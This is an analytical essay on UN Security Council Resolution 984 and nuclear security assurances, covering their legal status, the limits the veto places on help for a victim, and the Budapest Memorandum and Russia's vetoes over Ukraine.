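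The negative assurances were much more alike. Britain, France, Russia and the United States each declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. The main exception was for a non-nuclear-weapon state that invaded or attacked the nuclear power, its forces, its allies or a state to which it had a security commitment, and did so in association or alliance with another nuclear-weapon state. Britain added that a state in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations could not rely on the pledge, and the United States likewise made compliance a condition. China made no exceptions. It ruled out a nuclear first strike on any country, and promised that it would neither attack nor threaten non-nuclear-weapon states or nuclear-weapon-free zones with nuclear weapons. Only China's pledge covers threats, so any of the other four could threaten a non-nuclear-weapon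 state with nuclear attack without breaking its declaration. However, the Charter separately forbids the threat of force, and paragraph 3 of the resolution treats a threat of nuclear aggression as grounds for going to the Council.

### Whether the resolution binds the Council

The absence of the word "decides" and of any reference to Chapter VII is strong evidence that the resolution binds no one, but not proof. In its advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (1971) rejected the argument that only enforcement measures under Chapter VII are binding. Article 25, which obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, is outside Chapter VII and refers to decisions in general. The Court added that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only enforcement measures, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding.

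The Court then explained that to tell whether the Council has used its power to bind, one has to look at the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked, and any other circumstances that help to determine its legal consequences. The resolution before the Court, adopted in 1970, declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and "called upon" states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that finding. The Court held that both the declaration and the call were binding, although some had argued that the wording was only exhortation. It pointed out that the Council had earlier referred to its responsibility to secure compliance with members' obligations under Article 25.

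Resolution 984 does badly on every part of this test. Its terms mostly concern interests, intentions and means, whereas the Namibia resolution contained a finding of illegality and told states what to avoid. When the Council addresses other states' conduct, it invites or urges. The only Charter article it invokes by number is Article 51, which preserves a right but imposes no duty to help. In the discussions, China's representative called the draft "only one step" towards a legally binding instrument, and India's complained that it fell short of a binding legal commitment. Romania's representative, who welcomed it warmly, credited it with "significant political weight". The circumstances also count against it, because the nuclear powers offered the resolution when many non-aligned states were asking for a treaty, and the preamble describes the text as "a step in this direction".

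The Council also did not bind itself to a particular response. Kharrazi pointed out that the draft lacked an advance determination that a nuclear attack or threat constitutes a threat to international peace and security. It also lacked a trigger, an event or finding that would start the Council's response without a new decision on whether to respond. Elaraby asked for both. He wanted the resolution to provide that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, would "automatically trigger" an immediate response under Article 39 and the rest of Chapter VII.

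The preamble contains a weaker statement, that aggression with nuclear weapons "would endanger international peace and security". This is closer to the Charter's language on disputes that call for peaceful settlement than to the "threat to the peace" in Article 39. It also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, not threats to use them. France's own declaration came nearer to Article 39, with "would threaten international peace and security", but the sponsors did not put this wording in the joint text. After an attack, the Council would therefore have to make the Article 39 determination from scratch.

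Resolution 984 gave the Council no new legal duty. The Charter already gives it primary responsibility for peace and security, and Elaraby used this to argue against the draft. He pointed out that the Council already has to respond when one state threatens another with conventional weapons, "or even bows, arrows and spears". On that view, a promise to bring a nuclear threat to the Council's attention and seek assistance added nothing to what the victim of an ordinary invasion could expect. This is a little harsh, because the resolution does add a list of measures and an expectation that five named powers will ask for them. A government that then did nothing would find that harder to justify.

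### Whether the declarations bind the five powers

A government can bind its country by a declaration, without a treaty. The International Court of Justice set out the rule in the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, which Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. The French president and his ministers had publicly announced that these tests would end after that year's series. The Court held that such a statement creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the statement or gives anything in return. But the Court also said it would interpret narrowly any statement in which a state limits its own freedom of action.

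The 1995 declarations fit this rule well in some respects. The five governments made them publicly and at a high level. The American declaration came from the president, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 April 1995 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (1995). Britain called its non-use pledge an "undertaking", and China used "undertakes" for both its assurances. It is harder to show that the governments intended these words to have legal force.

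The International Court of Justice (1996) had an opportunity to decide whether the 1995 declarations and Resolution 984 were legally binding, but it did not rule on either. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance, and the Court agreed to answer on the understanding that it "states the existing law and does not legislate". In recounting the declarations and the resolution, the judges observed that several nuclear powers had undertaken not to use nuclear weapons against NPT parties but had reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances, and that the Security Council had not objected to these reservations. The judges also described all five powers as having undertaken, with only minor variations in wording, to refer a nuclear attack or threat to the Council and to act there for the victim, but this overstates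 what Russia declared.

George Bunn, the former American negotiator, thought the judges had answered the question by implication, at least for the non-use pledges. He made this argument in a 1998 letter to the editor, *Moving Toward 'Legally Binding' Negative Security Assurances*, published by the Arms Control Association. The judges had unanimously concluded that any threat or use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with "specific obligations under treaties and other undertakings which expressly deal with nuclear weapons". Bunn inferred from earlier passages of the opinion that "other undertakings" meant the assurances to NPT parties. The Court used the same word, "should", for complying with these undertakings as for complying with treaties and international law in general, which are certainly binding. He reasoned that it must therefore have regarded the assurances as binding too.

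Bunn also relied on recent remarks by Robert Bell, the National Security Council's senior director for defence policy and arms control. Bell said that a presidential directive of November 1997 reaffirmed the 1995 pledge, which he described as "codified in a UN Security Council resolution". He listed three cases in which the United States might still use nuclear weapons first: the attacker was nuclear-capable, was not in good standing under the NPT or an equivalent regime, or was attacking in alliance with a nuclear-capable state. He did not list a chemical or biological attack by a non-nuclear-weapon state in good standing, although officials had argued over whether to keep that option. Bunn took this to mean that the administration now treated the promise as legally binding for practical purposes, even though State Department lawyers had earlier concluded that it was only politically binding.

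Neither argument quite establishes a legal obligation. The Court's sentence requires respect for "specific obligations" under treaties and other undertakings, but it doesn't follow that every undertaking creates a legal obligation. The opinion is also advisory, and the judges recalled that such opinions go to the UN body that asks for them, not to states. Bell's word "codified" is wrong for a resolution in which the Council only took note of the pledge. A government may follow a policy consistently without considering itself legally bound by it, and a later government may change it.

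That is roughly what happened. About nine years later, Bunn gave a much less hopeful account in *More Than Words*, an article he wrote with Jean du Preez. It reports that every permanent member except China said the 1995 assurances were not legally binding. The Defense Department began asking for exceptions soon after the United States made its pledge. William Perry, President Clinton's defence secretary, said the country could respond devastatingly to a chemical attack without nuclear weapons, but added, about using them, that "we would not forswear that possibility". In 2002 a State Department spokesperson repeated the 1995 pledge but added that, if anyone used a weapon of mass destruction against the United States or its allies, Washington would not rule out "any specific type of military response".

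The United States also opposed making the pledge legally binding. At the 2005 NPT review conference, its delegation argued that the end of the Cold War had made non-use assurances less relevant, and that the real nuclear threats came from states violating the treaty and from non-state actors. In 2006 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's regular resolution calling for negotiations on binding negative assurances, saying it opposed a treaty on them "or any other binding instrument on security assurances". Bunn and du Preez thought this was against American interests, because the country's conventional superiority meant it did not need the nuclear option against states without nuclear weapons, and because refusing to give up that option encouraged others to seek such weapons. Their argument concerns what the United States should promise, so it does not make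 the 1995 pledge binding.

The nuclear powers' critics have some reply under the Nuclear Tests rule. Bunn and du Preez describe the assurances as part of a quid pro quo for the treaty's indefinite extension. States that accepted the extension could fairly say that they took the words at face value, and that a government may not accept the benefit of a public promise and later call it only political. This is the better argument for legal force, and it does not depend on what the Court meant by "other undertakings". Yet the same states had asked for binding assurances before the conference because they doubted that declarations would bind. At the next review conference, in 2000, all the treaty's parties agreed that legally binding negative assurances would strengthen the non-proliferation regime, which suggests they did not think they already had them.

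The non-use pledges of Britain, France, Russia and the United States are most probably political commitments, though a lawyer could argue otherwise in good faith. China's pledge is the most likely to be legally binding. It is unconditional, and China expressed it as an undertaking and, unlike the other four, did not deny its pledge's legal force. Even so, in the same declaration China also called for a legal instrument to assure non-nuclear-weapon states, perhaps to bind the other four.

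Whatever their legal status, the pledges contained little that was new. Goldblat concludes that the nuclear powers "did not enter into any new international commitments" on non-use through Resolution 984. The earlier pledges, which MCIS CNS reprints beside those of 1995, support this, and some of them were broader. In 1978 the United States had included states outside the NPT that had accepted a comparable binding commitment, but in 1995 it mentioned only the treaty's parties. Both Britain and the United States widened their exception to cover attacks on any state to which they had a security commitment. The Russian declaration omits the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It does improve on the Soviet pledge of 1978 by no longer excluding states with nuclear weapons on their territory.

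Goldblat is less critical of the positive assurances, which he finds more specific than those of 1968, but they are legally weaker than the non-use pledges. The American and British governments each affirmed an "intention", a word careful drafters use to avoid making a promise. France "pledges" and China "undertakes", so their assurances have a better claim to legal force, but they concern how each government will act within the Council. If those words are binding, a French or Chinese vote against any help for the victim would be hard to reconcile with them, since each government said it would act to ensure that the Council provided assistance. Either could still vote down a particular draft and maintain that its measures were not the "necessary" or "appropriate" ones. Russia's national declaration contains no promise of help, so it would not raise even that question of interpretation.

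### What other states owe a victim

States outside the group of five accepted no new obligation. The Council invited them to respond to a victim's request for aid, but they could decline. The United States went slightly further by declaring its view that UN members "should" take appropriate measures after such a request, but one government's declaration cannot bind other states. Any UN member could already bring a nuclear attack or threat before the Council, because Article 35 of the Charter allows members to raise disputes there.

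Other states could acquire a duty later, if the Council took a binding decision after an attack. The International Court of Justice stated in its Namibia opinion that all UN members must comply with such a decision, including those that voted against it and those that have no seat on the Council. An order to cut off trade with a nuclear aggressor would therefore bind governments that had never promised the victim anything. Until the Council adopts a binding decision, a state with burn specialists or radiation experts to spare can decline to send them without violating Resolution 984.

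## What kinds of help can a veto stop?

A government can send burn specialists to the victim of a nuclear attack without the Security Council's permission. But it needs a Council decision to make every other country stop trading with the attacker, and any permanent member can veto that decision. The table lists the steps from the victim's first letter to the Council through to compensation.

| Step | What has to happen | Open to a veto? | What states can do without the Council |
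|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The victim or any other state writes to the Council | No | No Council decision needed |
| Meeting | Nine members vote for the agenda, if anyone objects | No | Meet informally or elsewhere |
| Investigation | The Council orders an inquiry | Yes | Publish their own evidence |
| Finding of aggression | The Council makes a determination under Article 39 | Yes | Announce their own judgement |
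| Sanctions | The Council orders them under Article 41 | Yes | Cut their own ties with the attacker |
| Military force | The Council authorises it under Article 42 | Yes | Defend the victim after an armed attack |
| Technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid | The victim asks and states respond | No | No Council decision needed |
| Compensation | The Council recommends procedures | Yes | Support the victim's own claim |

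### Reaching the Council

A veto cannot stop a victim from notifying the Council, because notification requires no vote. The victim can write to the Council's president, any other UN member can do so on its behalf, and the nuclear powers have pledged to raise the matter as well. During the consultations on Resolution 984, some delegations doubted whether this pledge would bring a case before the Council. Jean-Bernard Mérimée, France's representative, told the UN Security Council in April 1995 that the French pledge to inform it immediately "should dispel any ambiguity or apprehension".

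Holding a meeting takes nine votes if a member objects. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the president can open a meeting that a member has requested, but if there is an objection, the whole Council votes on whether to continue. Sievers and Daws count 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them about adopting the agenda. China tried to stop a meeting on human rights in North Korea every year from 2014 to 2017. Security Council Report notes that the meeting went ahead each time, although in 2015 and 2016 it had exactly the nine votes it needed.

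Other requests have failed for lack of votes. In 1952 and 1953 the Council voted on whether to discuss Tunisia and Morocco, both then under French rule, but neither proposal got enough votes. In 2018 seven members wanted to hear the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on Syria, but Russia and China objected and only eight members voted in favour. The commissioner gave the briefing straight afterwards at an informal meeting.

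A permanent member can therefore keep a subject off the agenda if six other members also withhold their support. Seven governments are very unlikely to refuse to discuss a nuclear explosion in a city, but they could more easily dismiss a threat as bluster or another government's propaganda. Russia called the January 2022 meeting on its troops near Ukraine a provocation, and the meeting went ahead with only one vote to spare.

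The victim will also want to speak. Unless it has a seat on the Council, it needs an invitation, which no member can veto. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice up to 1954, records that in July 1946 nine members voted to let Canada join a discussion of atomic energy. The Soviet Union voted against and said the matter was not procedural, but the president invited Canada's representative to the table. In July 2023, Russia objected when Ukraine asked to take part in a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme, but the Council admitted Ukraine by twelve votes to two.

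### Establishing what happened

The permanent members' veto begins to apply when the Council moves from discussing a dispute to investigating it. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the UN Charter, the four sponsoring governments (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement on how the Council would vote. They accepted that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they wanted the veto to apply once the Council ordered an investigation, because an investigation could start a "chain of events" ending in enforcement.

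Members have sometimes disagreed about where this line falls. The United Nations study lists the creation of fact-finding bodies among the matters on which they disputed the majority required. One notable dispute came in May 1948 over Czechoslovakia, where communists had taken power that February. Because of the double veto, nine votes are sure to set up an inquiry only if no permanent member insists that the proposal is substantive.

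An inquiry would matter most when the facts were in doubt, such as when an attacker had smuggled in a weapon by ship or made its threat in private. If a veto blocked the inquiry, other governments could still publish satellite images, intercepted messages or measurements of fallout. But the accused government would call this evidence partisan, and governments that wanted to stay out of the crisis could say that nobody had established the facts.

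A permanent member can also veto the finding under Article 39 on which all enforcement depends. Razali Ismail, Malaysia's representative, pointed out at the Security Council meeting that the nuclear-weapon states are permanent members of the body that decides whether a threat is aggression or self-defence. An accused permanent member could claim self-defence and then block any finding to the contrary. Razali thought this made the assurance "at best questionable".

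Bunn and Timerbaev's 1993 draft of a Council resolution included a partial remedy. The Council would have recognised in advance that the threat or use of nuclear weapons against a state that had renounced them "would constitute a grave threat to international peace and security". After an attack, nobody could then have argued that the event was too minor or too local for Chapter VII. But the Council would still have had to decide whether the event had happened and who was responsible, and a permanent member could have vetoed either conclusion.

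A veto on the finding deprives governments of an official statement to show to their own parliaments, courts and banks. It does not make the attack lawful, and governments can still call it aggression and act on that view.

### Sanctions and force

A veto weakens sanctions more than any other form of help. Any government can restrict its own trade with an attacker, subject to its treaties and laws, but only the Council can require other countries to do the same, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. If a permanent member vetoes sanctions, the attacker can keep buying fuel and selling goods wherever governments are indifferent or sympathetic.

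Military help is different because, under Article 51, states can defend a victim of armed attack without a Council vote until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The veto can even work in the victim's favour, since a permanent member that is defending the victim can veto any Council order to stop.

However, Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", while Resolution 984 also concerns threats. Bunn and Timerbaev wrote that their proposed declaration would make clear that collective self-defence "against a nuclear threat or attack" was possible after a veto. The sentence they drafted mentions only a use of nuclear weapons. Leaving out threats may have been an oversight, but the law is also most uncertain there, because lawyers disagree about when a state may use force before an attack has begun.

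Without a Council vote, friendly states could still station troops in a threatened state with its consent, supply it with air defences, or warn the other side of retaliation. But they would have less legal freedom to act than after an attack, so a veto would hinder them more because they would rely more on the Council's authority.

### Aid and compensation

In paragraph 5 of Resolution 984, the Council has already invited states to send aid, and no permanent member can now use a veto to withdraw that invitation. A permanent member could veto any further measures the Council considered under the same paragraph. A veto could also obstruct aid if a government refused to let convoys cross its territory, because the organisers would then want the Council to authorise the crossing.

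The victim has to ask for this aid, and after a nuclear attack its government might be unable to. Ibrahim Gambari, Nigeria's representative, complained to the UN Security Council that the draft treated assistance as something a victim requests and not as the Council's duty. But the requirement also protects the victim from unwanted foreign intervention. Honduras's representative had criticised Resolution 984's 1968 predecessor, Resolution 255, for not specifying whether the Council needed the attacked state's consent before acting.

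Compensation is more exposed to a veto, because recommending "appropriate procedures" is not a procedural matter under the Charter. In theory, a permanent member that was a party to the dispute might have to abstain, but members have let that duty lapse. Even a successful recommendation would not force the attacker to pay. The victim's legal claim does not depend on the Council, since paragraph 6 refers to compensation "under international law". But the victim would need a court with jurisdiction, or some of the attacker's assets that a friendly government could seize.

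### Who the attacker is

The outcome of the same request depends heavily on who the attacker is. If the attacker is a permanent member, it can veto every decision marked "yes" in the table. The other four permanent members may sincerely intend to keep their promises and still be unable to get the Council to take any enforcement measures. The victim can count on a public meeting, whatever aid other states choose to send, and help with self-defence from any state willing to join in.

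An attacker protected by one of the five permanent members has less control over the outcome than an attacker with its own veto, because the protector has its own interests. The protector may veto a draft, but it may also abstain, agree to an investigation but refuse sanctions, or bargain the sanctions down until they have little effect. The French and Chinese declarations of 1995 should have some influence, since either government would find it hard to reconcile its declaration with protecting a nuclear aggressor.

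The assurances are strongest against an attacker that no permanent member would protect. In 1995 the most likely attackers of this kind were states outside the NPT or parties that had secretly broken it, and the representative of Honduras referred to "the ambiguous and undeclared nuclear policies of certain States against their regional neighbours". All five permanent members would have reason to punish such an attack, and with their support sanctions would need only four more votes. Delay, disagreement over the facts or fear of a further nuclear strike could still prevent effective action.

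A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the chance of successful Council action depends on who the attacker is likely to be. Suppose that if a certain state is attacked, there is a 60 percent chance that the attacker is a permanent member, a 20 percent chance that it is a state with a protector, and a 20 percent chance that it is a state without one. Suppose also that Council action never succeeds against a permanent member, but succeeds 20 percent of the time against a state with a protector and 90 percent of the time against a state without one.

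| Attacker (all figures invented) | Chance that this is the attacker | Chance that Council action succeeds | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| State with a protector | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| State without a protector | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | 22% |

Effective help from the Council would follow 22 percent of attacks. Another state might have no quarrel with any permanent member and one dangerous neighbour that nobody protects. If its chances were 10, 10 and 80 percent, effective help would follow 74 percent of attacks, with no change in the resolution or in the way the Council works. Calling the assurance either worthless or sound will therefore be wrong for many of the states that hold it.

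The 22 percent also leaves out deterrence, meaning attacks that never happen because the attacker expects a response. In the proportions of the first example, ten attacks would include six by permanent members, two by protected states and two by unprotected ones. If the assurance deterred one of the unprotected attackers, the success rate among the remaining nine attacks would fall to about 14 percent. The assurance would have prevented a nuclear attack, but its success rate would be lower because eight of those nine attacks would come from states that a veto protects.

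### The argument over the veto in 1995

Critics of the draft disagreed about which of these attackers it was aimed at. Nabil Elaraby of Egypt told the UN Security Council that since the five permanent members had solemnly offered not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states, the draft had to be directed at a country outside the NPT or a party that violated the treaty. He asked why it was then "vetoable". A permanent member that did not intend to attack anyone would not need a veto to protect itself.

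Anatoliy Zlenko of Ukraine started from the opposite assumption. Because the world officially recognised only five nuclear powers, he concluded that the assurances were ultimately directed at those five, as a way to deter one another. He suggested that they promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and that they might also give up the principle of unanimity, and with it the veto, whenever the Council dealt with the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. He welcomed the draft as a first step. He mentioned Russia only as one of the states that had given Ukraine assurances in Budapest four months earlier, not as a possible attacker.

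Elaraby's reasoning supports lifting the veto only where the attacker is an outsider, although he wanted the whole resolution to be exempt from it. Zlenko's proposal covered every attacker but only one subject. An ordinary resolution could not have given either change full legal effect, because the Charter sets the voting rule, and amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members. The five could have pledged not to use their vetoes in nuclear cases, but the draft contained no such pledge.

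Egypt also wanted what Elaraby called "a degree of automaticity", and Algeria's representative, Ramtane Lamamra, asked for assurances that would be set in motion by the Council's "automatic and unconditional action". The Council could have arranged this by voting on the measures in advance, before anyone knew who the attacker would be. A permanent member could then have stopped them only by persuading the Council to adopt a new resolution. Someone would still have had to confirm the attack and identify the attacker. Elaraby did not say who would do this if the Council could not agree.

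Nugroho Wisnumurti of Indonesia, speaking for the non-aligned parties to the NPT, asked how a "veto-bound Council" could ever stop an attack by one of the nuclear powers or take measures against it. Gambari of Nigeria likewise complained that the draft did not say what the Council would do if the aggressor was a permanent member. He looked forward to guarantees that "would not be vulnerable to the use of the veto". Both countries still voted for the resolution, Nigeria "without enthusiasm" and Indonesia as an initial step towards a binding treaty.

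The American, British, French and Chinese representatives did not mention the veto in their speeches, so readers have to piece together a defence from what they and their supporters said about other matters, and from the history of the Charter.

The resolution's supporters put the most weight on its joint sponsorship. Sir David Hannay stressed that the five nuclear powers had acted together for the first time to provide a common positive assurance, and Hungary's representative said that their "unity of intent" would be a powerful deterrent to nuclear aggression or blackmail. This is convincing if the attacker is an outsider, which would have to reckon with all five, but much less so if the attacker is one of the five, because its attack would have ended their unity. Hannay also attributed the joint action to an improved political climate, which implies that the cooperation might not continue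 if the climate worsened.

Self-defence is a better answer, because a veto cannot take the right away, and Mérimée read France's reaffirmation of Article 51 into the record. But the right is most useful to states that already have allies, and most of the non-aligned countries that complained about the veto had none. Razali also objected that by reaffirming the right in this context, the Council would be excusing the use of nuclear weapons by states that claimed to be defending themselves.

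A third defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined a Council that could act against them. In their statement at San Francisco, the sponsoring governments made a slightly different argument, that permanent members could not be expected to accept an obligation to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had not agreed to. The defence is open to question even as history. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law article on the veto's origins, treats it as an arrangement that seems always to have existed but could have turned out otherwise. Governments debated whether there should be a veto, what it should cover, and which states should hold it.

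Bunn and Timerbaev offer a stronger reason that does not depend on what anyone would have signed in 1945. They opposed giving more states a veto, but they also warned that any Council action against the existing five could endanger the survival of mankind. A Council-ordered war against a nuclear-armed permanent member might turn one nuclear attack into many. On this view, the attacker's veto is a crude safeguard against escalation that denies the victim the Council's help.

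This justifies a veto over military action against one of the five. It is a weak reason for letting a permanent member block an inquiry, a compensation scheme, or sanctions against a smaller state that it protects. The governments at San Francisco would have replied that one step leads to another, but the Council can order an investigation and stop there. Elaraby had asked about attackers outside the five, and none of the sponsors answered him. For such attackers, neither the danger of a war between great powers nor the great powers' refusal to join explains why one member should be able to stop all the others.

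### Whether the veto is the main obstacle

If the permanent members had accepted Ukraine's proposal and given up the veto in nuclear cases, nine votes would have been enough to authorise force against any attacker, but no state would have had to fight. The Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council through special agreements under Article 43. No state has ever concluded one, so in practice the Council permits governments to use force but does not require them to.

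After an armed attack, Article 51 already permits willing states to defend the victim. A Council vote would give them broader political support, help with bases and overflight, and perhaps more partners, but it would not reduce the risk that the attacker would use its nuclear weapons on them next. The nuclear powers showed their concern about that risk in the 1960s, when they refused to promise help even in a form that no veto could block. Bunn and Timerbaev wanted stronger assurances than the sponsors offered, but they too took care that their text "would not constitute a legal promise of assistance or an alliance".

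In the early 1990s vetoes were rare, but this was clearly not enough to produce effective help. By the two men's account, the permanent members had cast only one veto since May 1990, a Russian vote on paying for peacekeepers in Cyprus, yet the Council was unable to deal effectively with the war in the former Yugoslavia. The veto may still have had an effect, since the sponsors of a draft may weaken it to avoid one. A civil war is also a different problem from a nuclear attack.

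The invented example can be extended to separate the Council's permission to act from governments' willingness to do so. In this version there is no veto, but Council action succeeds in only 10 percent of cases against a permanent member, because few governments dare to carry it out, and in 50 percent of cases against a protected state. The figure for unprotected attackers stays at 90 percent. The total success rate rises from 22 to 34 percent, so about two thirds of attacks would still bring no effective help. If governments were bolder and action against permanent members succeeded half the time, the total would be 58 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how many governments would confront a nuclear-armed great power, an unknown number that voting rules cannot determine.

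The veto is probably not the main obstacle to military help. Fear of nuclear retaliation would keep most governments out of the fighting, and any government still willing to fight could rely on the right of self-defence, which doesn't require the Council's approval. The veto matters more when a state has been threatened but not yet attacked, because that right is less certain before an attack.

Governments risk much less by imposing sanctions than by going to war, and a Security Council vote for sanctions would oblige even reluctant governments to take part. If the vote is vetoed, willing governments cannot create that obligation themselves. How much the victim loses as a result depends on who the attacker trades with. If most of the attacker's trade is with countries that would impose sanctions anyway, they can do much of the damage without a vote. But a single veto may keep the attacker's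 economy running if its main customers are neutral or friendly.

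## What has the Council done when a permanent member was involved?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the Security Council has never voted on help for a state attacked with one. The closest case is Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory and received a written promise of Council action. One of the three countries that made the promise later invaded Ukraine with conventional forces.

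### The promise made in Budapest

Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994. The same day, in Budapest, the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). In the first three of its six paragraphs, the nuclear powers reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, refrain from the threat or use of force against it, and not use economic coercion to subordinate it to their own interests. The second paragraph also covers conventional arms, because it rules out using any of their weapons against Ukraine except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter.

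In paragraph 4, the positive assurance, the three powers promise to ask the Security Council for immediate action to help Ukraine if it becomes the victim of an act of aggression, or the object of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". In paragraph 5 they repeat their pledge not to use nuclear weapons, with the usual exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear power. In paragraph 6 all four countries agree to consult if a question arises about these commitments.

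Paragraph 4 applies in far fewer cases than the promises around it. A conventional invasion violates paragraphs 1 and 2, but it requires the other signatories only to consult with Ukraine. A nuclear attack would oblige all three powers to go to the Council, including Russia, even if Russia had launched it. France and China did not sign, but the United Nations Secretariat records that each gave Ukraine a separate assurance, and describes both as promises of non-use.

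Ukraine first asked for consultations in 2014, when Russian forces seized Crimea. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, was also in Paris but did not attend. President Vladimir Putin had argued that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. Lavrov later maintained that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's first three paragraphs. On 15 March Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid. Thirteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained.

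In October 2014, almost twenty years after signing the memorandum, Ukraine registered it with the United Nations. Under Article 102 of the Charter, a party cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, so registration removed one possible objection, but it did not settle whether the memorandum is a binding treaty. Ukraine asked for consultations again in February 2022, days before the full-scale invasion, and Russia again did not take part.

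### The vetoes of 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the next day the Council voted on a draft resolution from Albania and the United States. Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022) counts 81 countries as co-sponsors. The draft would have deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force against other states. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, vetoed the draft.

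The sponsors had already weakened the text to win more votes. According to PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues*, they removed both the reference to Chapter VII and a formal determination that Russia had committed acts of aggression and breached the peace, and they changed "condemns" to "deplores". Russia vetoed the draft even though, after these changes, it would not have imposed sanctions or authorised force.

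Without a reference to Chapter VII, the draft looked more like a decision on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, and the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting on such decisions. Norway's ambassador said Russia should have abstained, but she appealed to the spirit of the Charter, not to a rule that the Council's president had to apply, and Russia's vote counted.

Russia cast the second veto on 30 September, hours after Putin held a ceremony in Moscow to annex four Ukrainian regions. The new draft, again from Albania and the United States, was stronger than the February one. It described the attempted annexation as "a threat to international peace and security", which is close to the wording of Article 39, and demanded that Russia reverse it at once, according to UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council resolution condemning attempted annexation of Ukraine regions*.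 Ten members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained.

The sponsors did not expect to succeed. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), published before the vote, found that the draft had enough support for adoption but predicted that Russia would veto it. The vote put each government's position on record and made Russia defend the annexation alone.

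Russia could veto the Council's resolutions, but it could not get the Council to approve its own account of the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 it proposed a draft resolution on protecting civilians and delivering humanitarian aid there, with Belarus, North Korea and Syria as co-sponsors. Several delegates called the draft an attempt to justify the invasion, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine*. Only Russia and China voted for it and the other thirteen members abstained, so it fell seven votes short and failed without a veto.

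On 24 February 2025, three years after the invasion, the Council adopted Resolution 2774, in which it mourned the loss of life and implored a swift end to the conflict. The United States had drafted the resolution, and its delegate called it symbolic. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia and the United Kingdom abstained (United Nations, 2025). Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Mariana Betsa, objected that the text lacked "the qualification of the war as an aggression" (United Nations, *UN / UKRAINE*). Russia could accept a resolution that did not name an aggressor, and France and the United Kingdom disliked it but did not veto it.

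### Nuclear threats and an unused clause

Russia accompanied the invasion with nuclear threats. On the first day, Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert. On 21 September 2022, nine days before the second veto, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. He was about to claim four Ukrainian regions as Russian territory, so Ukraine could reasonably read this as a threat of nuclear attack if it tried to take them back.

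Ukraine therefore had an arguable case under paragraph 4 of the memorandum and paragraph 3 of Resolution 984, both of which cover threats. Russia would have replied that it was deterring NATO or defending itself, and could have vetoed any Council finding against it.

No government appears to have formally asked the Council to act under either provision. Ukraine came closest in March 2023, after Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. Its foreign ministry called for an emergency meeting and said it expected Britain, China, France and the United States to act, as permanent members with a special responsibility to prevent threats of nuclear aggression. The Council met on 31 March but adopted nothing.

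Ukraine may have seen little to gain from citing paragraph 4, which obliges the United States and Britain to seek Council action. The United States had already done so in February 2022, within a day of the invasion, although the paragraph did not clearly require it to. In substance, this kept the promise that James Baker described in 1992 as "a friend in court". The Council held a public debate and eleven members voted for the draft resolution, but Russia vetoed it.

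### Help from outside the Council

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, took up the war in an emergency session. On 2 March 2022 it deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, and in the same resolution condemned the increased readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. In October 143 members voted to reject the attempted annexation. These votes showed that most governments regarded Russia as the aggressor, which is roughly what the vetoed drafts would have done. But the Assembly can only recommend, and Russia ignored it. Support later fell. In February 2025, on the day the Council adopted Resolution 2774, only 93 countries voted for a Ukrainian text in the Assembly, and the United States voted against it.

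Ukraine received weapons and money on a scale that no Council resolution had promised. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, counted about €132 billion in aid allocated by European donors and €114 billion by the United States between January 2022 and the end of 2024. Article 51 of the Charter gave these governments legal grounds to arm a country under attack, and Russia could not veto their deliveries.

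NATO's members declined, however, to enforce a no-fly zone or send troops to fight. President Joe Biden explained in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. The same governments armed Ukraine without Council authority, which is good evidence that fear of nuclear escalation restrains military help more than the veto does. A government can also withdraw such help on its own. In March 2025 the United States suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week while it pressed Ukraine to negotiate.

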